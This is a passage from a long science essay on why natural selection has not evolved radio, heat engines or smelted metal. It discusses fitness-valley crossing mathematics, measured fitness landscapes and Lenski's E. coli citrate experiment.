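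So the lack of metal teeth is weak evidence of a missed opportunity. Metal would still have advantages over these materials, especially toughness in large pieces and electrical conductivity, which matters for radio.

### Half a radio

Radio could give an animal a silent alarm call or help it find others of its species. Both suggestions come from the journalist Michael Le Page, who wrote *Evolution: 24 myths and misconceptions*, a New Scientist series that PvM (2008) listed on the blog The Panda's Thumb. Le Page thinks radio is absent because half a radio may be useless. Lightning produces radio waves, but detecting them would give an animal no useful information, so selection would not favour a receiver. Without receivers, no animal would benefit from transmitting. He doubts that physics rules radio out, because engineers have built nanoscale receivers.

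Le Page may be too quick to dismiss lightning, since an animal in dry country might benefit from knowing where a distant storm was. His main point still holds, as simple algebra shows. Let A be how reliably animals transmit and R how reliably others respond, and suppose the fitness benefit is bAR, where b is a constant. If each unit of transmitting reduces fitness by c, selection favors more transmitting only when bR is greater than c. When no animal responds, R is zero and selection never favors transmitting. The same reasoning applies to responding when no animal transmits.

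Blythe and Scott-Phillips tested this kind of deadlock in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (2014), using simulated agents that searched a grid for food. Each agent had a light. Inherited settings controlled how often the agent moved, whether it headed towards lights, how often it switched its own light on and whether it did so when it found food. Agents that signalled and followed signals would have eaten more. Yet when all the settings started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each.

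In simulations, communication could evolve when agents started out with either the signal or the response. It evolved more readily if they already lit up at food than if they already followed lights. Moving helps an agent find food even when nobody signals, but a light brings no benefit unless others follow it. The difference disappeared when Blythe and Scott-Phillips cancelled out the advantage of moving. An animal with neither a radio transmitter nor a receiver is in much the same position as agents that start out motionless, although those agents are an extreme case.

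Electric fish show how real animals get past the deadlock. According to *The diversity and evolution of electric organs in Neotropical knifefishes*, the ability to sense electric fields evolved before the ability to produce them, probably from organs that detect movement in water. Some sharks and catfish have the sense but no electric organs. *Insights into electrosensory organ development, physiology and evolution* suggests that the sense was useful from the start because it revealed living prey. A fish with this sense could use its own weak discharge to find objects and later to communicate, and stronger discharges eventually served as weapons. Each stage was a stepping stone, an intermediate that is useful in itself and leads towards a further design.

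With these stages available, electric fish evolved six times, as *Gene and Allele-Specific Expression Underlying the Electric Signal Divergence* reports, usually by converting muscle into an electric organ. Their discharges range from a few millivolts to several hundred volts, according to *Cross-tissue and cross-species analysis of gene expression*. The ability to sense electric fields also seems to have evolved more than once. *Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis* favours a history in which an ancestor of most modern bony fish lost it and two later groups regained it. Light signals had a similar advantage, because many animals already had eyes and could see a glow as soon as it evolved. Bioluminescence has evolved dozens of times.

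An easier channel can also remove the need for a harder one. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* describes a simulation in which agents could tell others where food was through the timing of a signal, which built on their existing habit of returning to the nest. They could also have used the signal's strength, but that required sender and receiver to change together. When timing was available, communication by strength never evolved. Similarly, animals that could already communicate by sound may have had little need for radio.

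### What a living radio would need

Even a partial radio receiver that was useful would be hard to evolve. An eye works because one photon of visible light carries about 2 electronvolts, enough to change the shape of a pigment molecule. A radio photon at 1 gigahertz carries about 1/6,500 of the thermal energy kT, so it cannot trigger a molecule in this way. A receiver has to combine the effects of a great many photons, as an antenna and its circuit do.

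The standard antenna is half a wavelength long. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so at 1 gigahertz the wavelength is 30 centimetres and the antenna is 15 centimetres, short enough to fit on a pigeon. But nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, and at that frequency a half-wave antenna would be 150 kilometres long. A living transmitter would therefore need a source of oscillation about a million times faster than nerves. Shorter antennas work, but poorly. At 1 gigahertz, a 1-centimetre antenna has a radiation resistance (a measure of how well it turns current into waves) of about 0.2 ohms, against 73 for the half-wave version, so even slight electrical resistance in its material wastes most of the power.

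Body fluid conducts electricity about 40 million times less well than copper. By a rough calculation, an antenna made from a column of body fluid 15 centimetres long and 1 centimetre thick would lose about nine-tenths of its power as heat. If two birds had such antennas and one transmitted with 1 milliwatt, well under 1 percent of the power a small songbird uses at rest, the signal at 100 metres would still be hundreds of thousands of times stronger than the thermal noise in a channel 1 kilohertz wide. Power and conductors are therefore smaller obstacles than the fast oscillator and a matching detector.

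Electric fish don't get around these obstacles. Their fields barely radiate and weaken with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes a source eight times as strong. Radio wouldn't serve the fish well anyway, since seawater absorbs gigahertz waves within centimetres.

Cells might give off radio waves by accident. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Can Organisms Sense via Radio Frequency?* announced a $3.3 million project to look for biological radio signals, prompted by European reports of gigahertz emissions from cultured cells. The team planned to measure animals in shielded rooms and test whether radio waves make brittle stars glow. Scripps acknowledged that nobody had seen an organism communicate by radio without technology, and one of the engineers said the hardest part would be telling a purposeful signal from a side effect. Even a side effect would matter for Le Page's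 argument, because stray emissions that revealed a predator or a mate would be worth detecting.

### Heat engines

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and releases the rest at a lower one. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the two temperatures limit its efficiency. In modern terms, the largest fraction it can turn into work is

η = 1 − T<sub>cold</sub> / T<sub>hot</sub>,

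with both temperatures in kelvin. An animal with a body at 310 K (37 °C) in surroundings at 300 K (27 °C) could get at most 1 − 300/310, or about 3 percent. Muscle does much better. Physiologists who compare cyclists' oxygen use with their pedalling power find that people turn roughly 20 to 25 percent of the energy they burn into work. To reach 25 percent with its cold side at 300 K, even a perfect heat engine would need a hot side at 400 K. That is 127 °C, slightly above the highest temperature at which any organism is known to grow.

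Small size makes a temperature difference even harder to maintain. Heat takes about L²/α to spread across a distance L, where α is the thermal diffusivity, about 1.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> square metres per second for water. It crosses a centimetre of still water in about 12 minutes but a micrometre, the width of a bacterium, in about 7 microseconds. Keeping opposite sides of a one-micrometre layer of water 10 degrees apart would take a flow of heat about 6,000 times as intense as full sunlight, far more than a bacterium produces.

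Carnot's limit does not apply to chemical motors, because they work at a single temperature. When ATP binds to a motor protein and splits, the protein changes shape, which does the work directly. The protein kinesin, which hauls cargo inside cells, moves 8 nanometres for each ATP molecule and can pull against a force of about 6 piconewtons. At that force, it does 0.3 electronvolts of work per ATP molecule, about 60 percent of the roughly 0.5 electronvolts that the molecule releases in a cell. Muscle combines vast numbers of similar motors, so large animals also have a good alternative to a heat engine.

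The bombardier beetle probably comes closest to having a heat engine. It mixes chemicals in an abdominal chamber, where the reaction heats them to boiling, and gas and steam drive out a hot spray. Heat does some of the work of expelling the spray, but the beetle benefits because the spray hurts, not because it uses fuel efficiently.

The first commercially successful steam engines were also far less efficient than muscle. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned about 1 percent or less of its fuel's energy into work. It was still useful because it pumped water out of mines and could burn coal, a fuel that horses cannot use. Later engineers improved it by using hotter steam and better-made metal parts. Animals with equally poor engines would have needed more food than competitors with muscles. We can therefore infer little about natural selection's ability as a designer from its failure to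 produce heat engines, since they would not have raised fitness in most bodies.

### Woodpeckers and toolmakers

In a chapter of *The rise and fall of the third chimpanzee* on why nobody has heard from alien civilisations, Jared Diamond (1991) doubted that radio would have evolved somewhere given enough species and time, as eyes and wings did repeatedly. He pointed to woodpeckers, which all descend from a single origin even though a bird that can dig into living wood gets insects and sap all year and a safe, dry nest. Most of the necessary traits, such as a stiff tail and a long tongue, have evolved in other animals too, and the special features of the skull have recognisable precursors.

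To test whether woodpeckers had driven out their rivals, Jared Diamond looked at places woodpeckers never reached, including New Guinea, Australia and Madagascar. Several birds there dig into dead wood, as do the striped possum and the aye-aye, a primate that pulls out insects with a very long finger. None of them can excavate living wood. He argued that if such a rewarding way of life can stay vacant for so long, nobody should expect radios, which do much less to feed an animal, to evolve on other planets.

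The island evidence is a good argument against the idea that evolution fills every valuable niche, but it comes from only a handful of places. Later findings have also weakened another of his examples. He wrote that no higher animal had evolved an enzyme to digest cellulose, the main material of plant cell walls. In 1998 biologists showed that termites have their own cellulase gene, and they have since found such genes in other invertebrates. Vertebrates still rely on microbes to digest cellulose. So the step was hard for some lineages, but less so for animals in general.

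The comparison with radio has a larger problem. He remarked that no fossil animal had left even a primitive transmitter, and that our own lineage had none for nearly all of its seven million years. But whereas woodpeckers evolved their bills, people built radio within a few generations, with brains and hands that had evolved for other uses. The relevant precursors are therefore intelligence and dexterity. He anticipated this objection, replying that few animals have much of either and that chimpanzees, which have a little of both, have not been very successful. That is an argument about how rarely toolmakers evolve, and the absence of transmitters among fossil animals does not strengthen it.

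If toolmaking counts, evolution did reach smelted metal, radio and heat engines, by producing an animal that could use fire. A furnace can be at 1,100 °C while the person tending it stays at 37 °C, and a copper wire doesn't have to grow from a cell. Toolmaking therefore lets evolution indirectly produce things that a body can't contain. This route also depends on where an animal lives, because even a very intelligent dolphin couldn't light a fire in the sea.

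People still needed intermediate steps to reach smelting. The oldest known copper smelting took place around 5000 BC at Belovode, in Serbia, and archaeologists had long suspected that its smelters learned from potters. Amicone and colleagues tested this idea on 88 pieces of pottery from Belovode and from Pločnik, in southern Serbia. They concluded that smelting and graphite-painted pottery appeared at about the same time, so neither led to the other. Both drew on older experience with dark, polished pots, made by limiting the air in the fire. People wanted those pots for their own sake, as they did the green and black minerals later used as copper ore. Iran and possibly Iberia may have been separate early centres of metalworking, which suggests that smelting was not a freak discovery once people had kilns and ore.

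The objection also means that these technologies should not be counted as three separate failures of evolution. People built all of them with the same brains and hands, so their absence from other species mostly reflects the absence of other toolmakers. The heat limit on smelting cannot explain why toolmakers are rare, since human brains work at 37 °C with protein and water. At most, radio suggests that toolmakers may be rare because toolmaking depends on abilities that bring no benefit until another one is in place.

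## The mathematics of crossing a fitness valley

An ability that brings no benefit until another is in place is hard, but not impossible, to evolve. A useless or slightly harmful mutation may persist by luck until a second mutation makes it useful. Population geneticists can calculate the average wait for both mutations, which ranges from thousands of generations to many times the age of the universe. Whether a fitness valley is a hard step depends on how long that wait is.

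### Two ways across

A simple model has a population of N asexual organisms, such as bacteria that reproduce by dividing. The original type has fitness 1. A first mutation arises in each organism with probability μ<sub>0</sub> per generation and lowers fitness to 1 − δ. Carriers of the first mutation acquire a second with probability μ<sub>1</sub> per generation, and the two together raise fitness to 1 + s. Here δ is the depth of the valley and s is the fitness gain from crossing it. If δ is zero, the intermediate is neutral and the valley is a plateau.

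New carriers of the first mutation appear at a rate of Nμ<sub>0</sub> per generation, and nearly all of their lineages die out. The unknown is p, the chance that a new carrier has descendants with both mutations that take over the population. The average wait for such a carrier is 1/(Nμ<sub>0</sub>p) generations.

A population can cross a valley by sequential fixation, in which the first mutation spreads to the whole population by genetic drift, the random variation in how many offspring each organism leaves, and the second mutation then arises and spreads. A neutral mutation has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population, because each of the N organisms is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. Neutral intermediates therefore become fixed at a rate of Nμ<sub>0</sub> × 1/N = μ<sub>0</sub>, regardless of population size. For a harmful mutation the chance is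 (e<sup>δ</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>Nδ</sup> − 1), which shrinks exponentially as N grows. If the mutation reduces fitness by 1 percent, its chance is about one in two million in a population of 1,000 and effectively zero in a population of a million.

The other way is stochastic tunnelling, in which the second mutation arises while carriers of the first are still rare, so most of the population never becomes less fit. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) points out that a tunnelling double mutant has to be fitter than both the intermediate and the original type, whereas one that arises after the first mutation has fixed only has to be fitter than the intermediate.

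### How long the wait is

Suppose first that the intermediate is costly. A new carrier leaves on average 1 − δ carriers in the next generation, (1 − δ)<sup>2</sup> in the one after and so on, which adds up to 1/δ. With a cost of 1 percent, a lineage therefore includes about 100 carriers on average before it dies out. Each has a chance μ<sub>1</sub> of producing a double mutant, and a double mutant has a chance of about s of taking over. (Yudkowsky's formula had 2s because it assumes a different pattern of births and deaths, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) So p is about μ<sub>1</sub>s/δ, and the population crosses at a rate of

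Nμ<sub>0</sub>μ<sub>1</sub>s/δ per generation.

If the intermediate is neutral, the lineages that matter are the rare ones that drift to a large size. A neutral lineage lasts T generations with a probability of about 1/T. If it does last that long, it has grown to about T members and has included about T<sup>2</sup> carriers in total. A successful double mutant becomes likely once T<sup>2</sup>μ<sub>1</sub>s reaches 1, which happens when T = 1/√(μ<sub>1</sub>s). The chance of lasting that long is √(μ<sub>1</sub>s), so the rate is

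Nμ<sub>0</sub>√(μ<sub>1</sub>s) per generation.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derive both results. They also consider what can happen first to a single carrier, which may die, divide or produce a successful double mutant. When all the rates are small, their equation reduces to

p<sup>2</sup> + δp = μ<sub>1</sub>s.

If δ is much larger than 2√(μ<sub>1</sub>s), the p<sup>2</sup> term is negligible and the formula for a deleterious intermediate follows. If δ is much smaller, the δp term is negligible and the formula for a neutral intermediate follows.

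Both formulas hold only when the population is large enough for tunnelling to be faster than fixation, with N well above 1/√(μ<sub>1</sub>s) for a neutral intermediate or (1/δ) ln(δ<sup>2</sup>/μ<sub>1</sub>s) for a harmful one. In addition, s must be small but well above 1/N, and Nμ<sub>0</sub> must be below 1 so that successful lineages seldom overlap, although the formula for a harmful intermediate also holds in considerably larger populations. Both formulas assume the mutations occur in one particular order; if either can come first, the wait halves. Weissman and colleagues simulated the process 500 times for each combination of settings, and the average waits agreed closely with the theory except near Nμ<sub>0</sub> = 1, where errors reached about 30 percent.

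Suppose a population has a million organisms, each mutation occurs at a rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the first mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent while the two together raise it by 1 percent (N = 10<sup>6</sup>, μ<sub>0</sub> = μ<sub>1</sub> = 10<sup>−8</sup>, s = δ = 0.01). A new carrier of the first mutation appears about once in 100 generations. Its chance of success is 10<sup>−8</sup> × 0.01/0.01 = 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the population waits about 10<sup>10</sup> generations. If the first mutation is neutral, the chance is √(10<sup>−10</sup>) = 10<sup>−5</sup> and the wait is about 10<sup>7</sup> generations. Both formulas apply because the population is above their thresholds, which are about 1,400 organisms for the valley and 100,000 for the plateau.

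For animals that breed once a year, 10<sup>10</sup> generations is more than twice the age of the Earth, while 10<sup>7</sup> generations is 10 million years, a small part of the fossil record. The whole difference comes from a 1 percent fitness disadvantage in the intermediate, which is too small for a naturalist to notice. An intermediate counts as neutral here only if its disadvantage is well below 2√(μ<sub>1</sub>s), which is 0.002 percent. A population of a billion bacteria that divide every hour would cross the same valley much sooner, in about 10<sup>7</sup> generations, or a little over a thousand years.

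Almost all of this time passes before a successful lineage of less fit intermediates arises. That lineage typically lasts about 1/δ, or 100, generations before it produces the double mutant, which then takes a few thousand more to spread. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) finds that crossings are also very rare but fast when conditions alternate between phases.

A small population can cross a valley sooner than a large one. By the fixation formula, a population of 200 would cross the example valley in roughly 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> generations, about thirty times faster than the population of a million, because selection in so small a population is too weak to keep a slightly harmful mutation from spreading. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) shows that splitting a population into partly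 isolated groups can speed up crossing for this reason. The speed-up is large only if the groups are small enough to cross by fixation.

Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, found another way to weaken selection. In their simulations of 100 cells, genetically identical cells differed in fitness, for example because of chemical marks on their DNA. A harmful mutation in an unusually fit cell could spread because of that cell's other advantages. This helped only if cells passed on the differences for more than about ten divisions.

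### More than two mutations

If a benefit needs three mutations and both intermediate stages reduce fitness, the double mutant's chance of success falls from s to μs/δ. Each further equally harmful stage multiplies the chance by another μ/δ and the wait by δ/μ, which is a million in the example. The table gives the average waits for the example population when the mutations must occur in a fixed order.

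| Mutations needed | Each intermediate costs 1 percent | All intermediates neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10<sup>10</sup> generations | 10<sup>7</sup> generations |
| 3 | 10<sup>16</sup> generations | about 10<sup>8</sup> generations |
| 4 | 10<sup>22</sup> generations | about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> generations |

Even at one generation per hour, 10<sup>16</sup> generations would take about eighty times the age of the universe. This steep dependence on the valley's width remains when conditions alternate. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) finds that, in a model with alternating conditions, the crossing rate is still proportional to the mutation rate raised to the power L, where L is the number of mutations needed.

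A wider plateau is far less of a problem. In a very large population, requiring a third mutation multiplies the wait by (s/μ)<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 32, if the intermediates are neutral. A population of a million is slightly too small for that formula. Its quickest route is to fix the first mutation by drift, which takes about 1/μ = 10<sup>8</sup> generations, and then tunnel to the third. As with the eye and the wheel, the number of parts matters less than how much each incomplete version reduces fitness.

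### What a designer has to know

A designer can skip the intermediate by making both changes at once. Evolution can also skip it when one birth happens to include both mutations, but in the example this takes about 10<sup>12</sup> generations, a hundred times longer than tunnelling.

The designer still has to know which two changes to make. A genome of a million DNA letters has three million possible single-letter changes, because each letter can become any of three others. There are about 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> possible pairs of changes, and a million times as many sets of three. Each extra change would therefore also make a designer's blind search about a million times longer. Directed design is faster only to the extent that the designer has a theory, a model or a working example that rules out most combinations.

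A designer who does have one may need little information. Picking one pair out of 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> takes about 42 bits, less than the information in ten random letters. A valley like this could delay a lineage of animals for longer than the Earth has existed and still be a chance-event hard step, whose product is simple to specify.

Models can supply some of this knowledge. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* tests a program that proposes changes at several sites of a protein at once and learns from the results, within a limit of 480 measurements. Three sites alone allow 8,000 combinations of amino acids. For the enzyme TrpB, the program did not reliably find the best sequence within the limit, but it found many other highly active ones.

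### Sex and recombination

Most animals mix the genes of two parents. This recombination can bring together two mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them in the next generation. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, calculated which effect is stronger. Let r be the chance that recombination separates two genes in one generation, and s the selective advantage of having both mutations. Small amounts of recombination tend to help, and the best value of r is about s/2. Once r is well above s, recombination breaks up the good combination faster than selection can spread it.

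In one case, with a population of 100 million, the intermediate mutants were only 0.005 percent less fit than the original type, and the final combination was 5 percent fitter. Recombination at the best rate made the crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population, while frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower. If the intermediates' disadvantage is more than half the final combination's advantage, as in the worked example, any recombination slows the crossing.

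Frequent recombination is so harmful because selection then acts on each gene by its average effect. Suppose that a fraction x of the population carries the second mutation. The first mutation costs δ in organisms without the second and adds s + δ in those with it, so it is favoured only when

x > δ/(s + 2δ).

The same holds for the second mutation. Yudkowsky's mutation B also could not spread until A was common, but A was useful by itself. Here both mutations have to become fairly common by drift while selection acts against them. Weissman and colleagues show that the wait grows roughly as e<sup>Nδ²/s</sup> when δ is well below s but not negligible. With a million organisms (N), a benefit (s) of 1 percent and a cost (δ) of only 0.1 percent, both mutations have to drift to about 8 percent of the population, and the wait is more than 10<sup>40</sup> generations. An asexual population would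 need about 10<sup>9</sup> generations.

This applies to genes on different chromosomes, for which r is one half. Recombination separates two mutations a thousand letters apart within one human gene only about once in 100,000 births, so they behave much as they would in an asexual population. Small populations also avoid the exponential delay. With 10,000 organisms, roughly the estimated long-term effective population size of human ancestors, the exponent in this example falls to 1. But new mutations then arise so rarely that any particular pair would still take around 10<sup>11</sup> generations.

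### Many possible routes

These waits are all for one particular pair or set of mutations, but a population usually has many ways to improve. Weissman and colleagues show that if any of M different second mutations would complete the design, a population crosses a valley with a harmful intermediate M times faster and a neutral plateau √M times faster. With 10,000 suitable second mutations, the wait in the example drops from 10<sup>10</sup> generations to about 10<sup>6</sup>. Because pairs of mutations vastly outnumber single ones, large populations might find useful pairs sooner than useful single mutations. Weissman and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened in a surface protein of the influenza virus.

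A single beneficial mutation can also keep a population from acquiring a pair of mutations that would help more. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled populations that could evolve either a small immediate gain or a larger one across a fitness valley. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to evolve the smaller gain. Smaller populations sometimes fixed the harmful first mutation of the pair by drift, and larger ones could tunnel to the better pair before the immediately beneficial mutation had spread.

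The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, worried that such traps were everywhere. In a passage quoted by *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), he wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" and leave innumerable higher ones out of reach. But his picture of hills on a map has only two dimensions, while a gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. The gene is a local optimum only if all 3,000 neighbours are less fit. If fitness were completely random, the chance of this would be 1 in 3,001.

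The theorist Sergey Gavrilets used this fact to develop a different picture. His 1997 paper with the mathematician Janko Gravner, *Percolation on the fitness hypercube and the evolution of reproductive isolation*, treats each genotype as randomly viable or inviable. If each genotype has n neighbours and more than about one in n genotypes is viable, each viable genotype leads on average to more than one other, and the paths keep branching. One connected network of viable genotypes then extends across the landscape, although it includes most viable genotypes only if their share is well above one in n. For the 1,000-letter gene, such a network appears once slightly more than one genotype in 3,000 is viable. A population on this network could drift a long way along ridges of nearly equal fitness without entering a valley.

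*Game changing mutation* (Edhan and Hellman, 2025) models the genes of a sexual population as players in a game whose shared payoff is the organism's fitness. The population settles on a combination of gene variants that no change to a single gene would improve. A new variant of one gene adds a move to the game and can make that combination unstable, so a single mutation may be enough to carry the population past a valley. But the model assumes that populations are infinite and that the variants of different genes combine independently.

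Extra dimensions can open a way around a valley, but these arguments don't prove that they always do. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews a widely used family of models in which each gene interacts with only a few others. In these models, uphill paths between distant genotypes almost certainly disappear as the number of genes grows, even though the landscape is not very rugged. Some pairs of genes conflict whatever the rest of the genome contains, so no change elsewhere can remove the obstacle.

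Drift along Gavrilets's ridges has no direction, so a population can wander for a very long time on a plateau next to an improvement. In a landscape based on Biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program grows from a few numerical genes, 32 percent of simulated populations were still wandering after a million steps. The other 68 percent had stopped at a local optimum.

### Measured landscapes

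Biologists can now measure small fitness landscapes instead of assuming their shape. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied an enzyme that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs and the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine DNA letters in its gene, which encode three neighbouring amino acids, and measured fitness in the presence of the drug for more than 260,000 of the 262,144 possible versions. The landscape had 514 peaks. By Wright's reasoning, most populations should get stuck on a low one.

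Papkou and colleagues found many paths that reach the highest peaks through steps that each increase fitness. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares these peaks to Mount Fuji, with its wide slopes, rather than to the Matterhorn. The ecologist James O'Dwyer told the magazine that nobody could have taken this result for granted.

The comparison with Mount Fuji also has a mathematical form, which *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes:

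F(g) = −c·d(g, g*) + η(g).

Here F(g) is the fitness of genotype g, d is the number of mutations separating it from a reference genotype g*, c is the steepness of the overall slope and η is random noise. When c is zero, the landscape is pure noise. According to Srivastava and colleagues, any overall slope makes an uphill path to g* very likely when there are many sites. A landscape can therefore have many local peaks and still have an uphill path to g*. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* applies the same idea to measured data by dividing the average slope of the best-fitting smooth landscape by the typical deviation from it.

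It is less certain whether populations would use these paths. Srivastava and colleagues report that a landscape measured for another bacterial protein, TetR, is also rugged yet navigable. But they cite a 2025 analysis by Li and Zhang, which found that higher peaks can generally be reached by uphill paths from more genotypes, though this does not guarantee that populations will reach them. A genotype with an uphill path to the highest peak may also have uphill paths to many others. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose a measure of where populations end up, which weights each peak's height by the probability of reaching it.

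The measured landscapes are also small. Varying three amino acids in a working enzyme shows how easily selection can adjust an existing part, but is much weaker evidence of whether selection could assemble a radio receiver, whose early stages may all be useless.

### Valleys that genes do cross

Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, asked how often whole genes cross valleys when many routes are open. They simulated short proteins of 16 amino acids whose fitness depended on folding into the right shape. They limited the simulated populations to 200 but matched the total number of new mutations per generation to their estimate for human mitochondrial DNA. They then traced the ancestry of sampled genes over the equivalent of six million years.

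Nelson and Grishin measured the depth of a valley as 2N times its fitness cost. On this scale, populations of different sizes gave similar results. About 36 percent of the sampled genes had crossed a valley deeper than 9, and about 3 percent one deeper than 28. For somewhat longer stretches of protein, they estimated that about 10 percent had crossed one of the deeper valleys, close to other researchers' estimate for mitochondrial RNA.

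Such valleys are deep in that drift alone would rarely carry a population across them. But with the population of 2,500 that Nelson and Grishin assume for human mitochondria, a depth of 28 means a fitness reduction of only about 0.6 percent. Mitochondrial DNA also mutates unusually fast, so the simulated populations produced about two new mutations in the gene per generation, compared with one first mutation per hundred generations in the worked example. In the deepest crossings, a second mutation mostly undid the damage by restoring a similar amino acid at the same site. The simulations are good evidence that genes often pass through slightly harmful states, but weaker evidence that they reach new functions that way.

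### Landscapes that take too long to climb

Even on a landscape without valleys, natural selection can fail to reach the peak because the path up may be too long. In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev (2019) constructed single-peaked landscapes on which a population that always takes the best available mutation needs an astronomical number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues quote his example of a genotype with 120 sites, for which reaching the peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang even if a new mutation took over the population every second.

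A path across only 120 sites can be that long because the population keeps reversing earlier changes. Whether a mutation helps depends on the state of other sites, so a useful mutation may later become harmful and then useful again. With two states per site, 120 sites allow about 10<sup>36</sup> genotypes, and an uphill path can pass through a great many of them.

The slow landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues describe also contain short routes. These landscapes have no pair of mutations that are each harmful alone but beneficial together, so they have a single peak, even when some sites are held fixed. So from any starting point, changing at least one of the sites that differ from the peak to the peak's version immediately raises fitness. Repeating this reaches the peak in at most 120 steps, all uphill. A designer who knew where the peak was could follow this route, but selection favors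 mutations by their immediate benefit and can miss it.

Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or even exist there. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real evolution from these models, which simplify it greatly, for example by assuming that one mutation takes over at a time and that the environment never changes. Even so, Kaznatcheev's result means that finding an uphill path to a design is not enough to show that evolution could have reached it in the time available.

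## Evolution observed in bacteria and in computer programs

Biologists can also watch populations evolve and see which steps take longest. In one experiment, bacteria were surrounded by a plentiful food for about 31,500 generations before any of them could eat it. In another, self-copying computer programs evolved a complicated function, but only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions.

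### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask holding 10 millilitres of liquid with a little glucose. Every day someone moves a hundredth of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, to about 500 million cells, before the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 generations (log<sub>2</sub> 100). The bacteria reproduce asexually and the populations never mix, so anything new has to come from mutation. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

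The liquid also contains citrate, about 12 times as much as glucose. Lenski, in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, explains that citrate helps the bacteria absorb traces of iron. He remembers wondering whether they would evolve the ability to eat the citrate. He thought this might be either easy, in which case all 12 populations would soon do it, or impossible.

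*E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this fact to identify the species. It already has enzymes that can break citrate down inside the cell and a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate in, but this gene stays off when there is oxygen. Before Lenski's experiment, researchers had reported only one spontaneous mutant, in 1982, that could grow on citrate with oxygen present.

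In January 2003 one of the flasks turned unusually cloudy. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that every earlier cloudy flask had been contaminated, so the laboratory threw the culture out and restarted the population from its sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. Tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* growing on citrate and that they carried mutations found only in that population. The first weak citrate users had appeared just before generation 31,500. None of the other 11 populations has gained the ability after 75,000 generations.

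### Replaying the experiment

The long delay had two plausible explanations. The ability might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that works only in cells that already carry certain others. Gould had proposed a thought experiment for such questions, in which one replays "life's tape" to see whether the same creatures evolve again. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) quotes his regret that nobody could perform it, but frozen ancestors make a small version possible.

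Blount, Borland and Lenski published their replays in 2008. They revived cells from many points in the population's past and looked for new citrate users. They found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, which means that the true rate for that strain is probably below one in 2.8 trillion. They also found none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations were significantly more likely to produce citrate users. So at least one mutation that had arisen by generation 20,000 must have made citrate use more likely to evolve, without raising the general mutation rate.

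In 2012 Blount and colleagues described the genetic steps after sequencing 29 samples from the population. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed *citT* next to a promoter (a switch for a gene) that is active when oxygen is present. This allowed only weak growth on citrate, but extra copies of the new arrangement then strengthened it. The *citT* protein exports a nutrient called succinate in exchange for citrate, and a further mutation near another gene, *dctA*, let the cells recover the succinate. Soon after generation 33,000, the strong citrate users had made the population several times larger.

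Later studies clarified what the preparatory mutations did. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one that helped cells grow on acetate and also helped the first, weak citrate users avoid extinction. Some of the bacteria released acetate, and others fed on it. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, adapting to acetate seems to have altered the cells' metabolism so that taking in citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful.

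Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the population also had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition subsided. In the early generations, large improvements in growth on glucose were common, and a lineage with a slight benefit from citrate would soon have lost to a lineage with one of these improvements. By generation 31,000, such improvements had become rarer.

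This is path dependence with a known mechanism. In the original strain, switching on *citT* reduced fitness. Selection later favoured mutations that helped the bacteria use acetate, and these mutations happened to make using citrate beneficial too.

### The dispute over how hard the step was

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) suspected that evolving to use citrate was hard only because of how Lenski's laboratory fed the bacteria. In some of their flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, left the bacteria hungry for the rest of the week, then moved a hundredth of them to fresh liquid.

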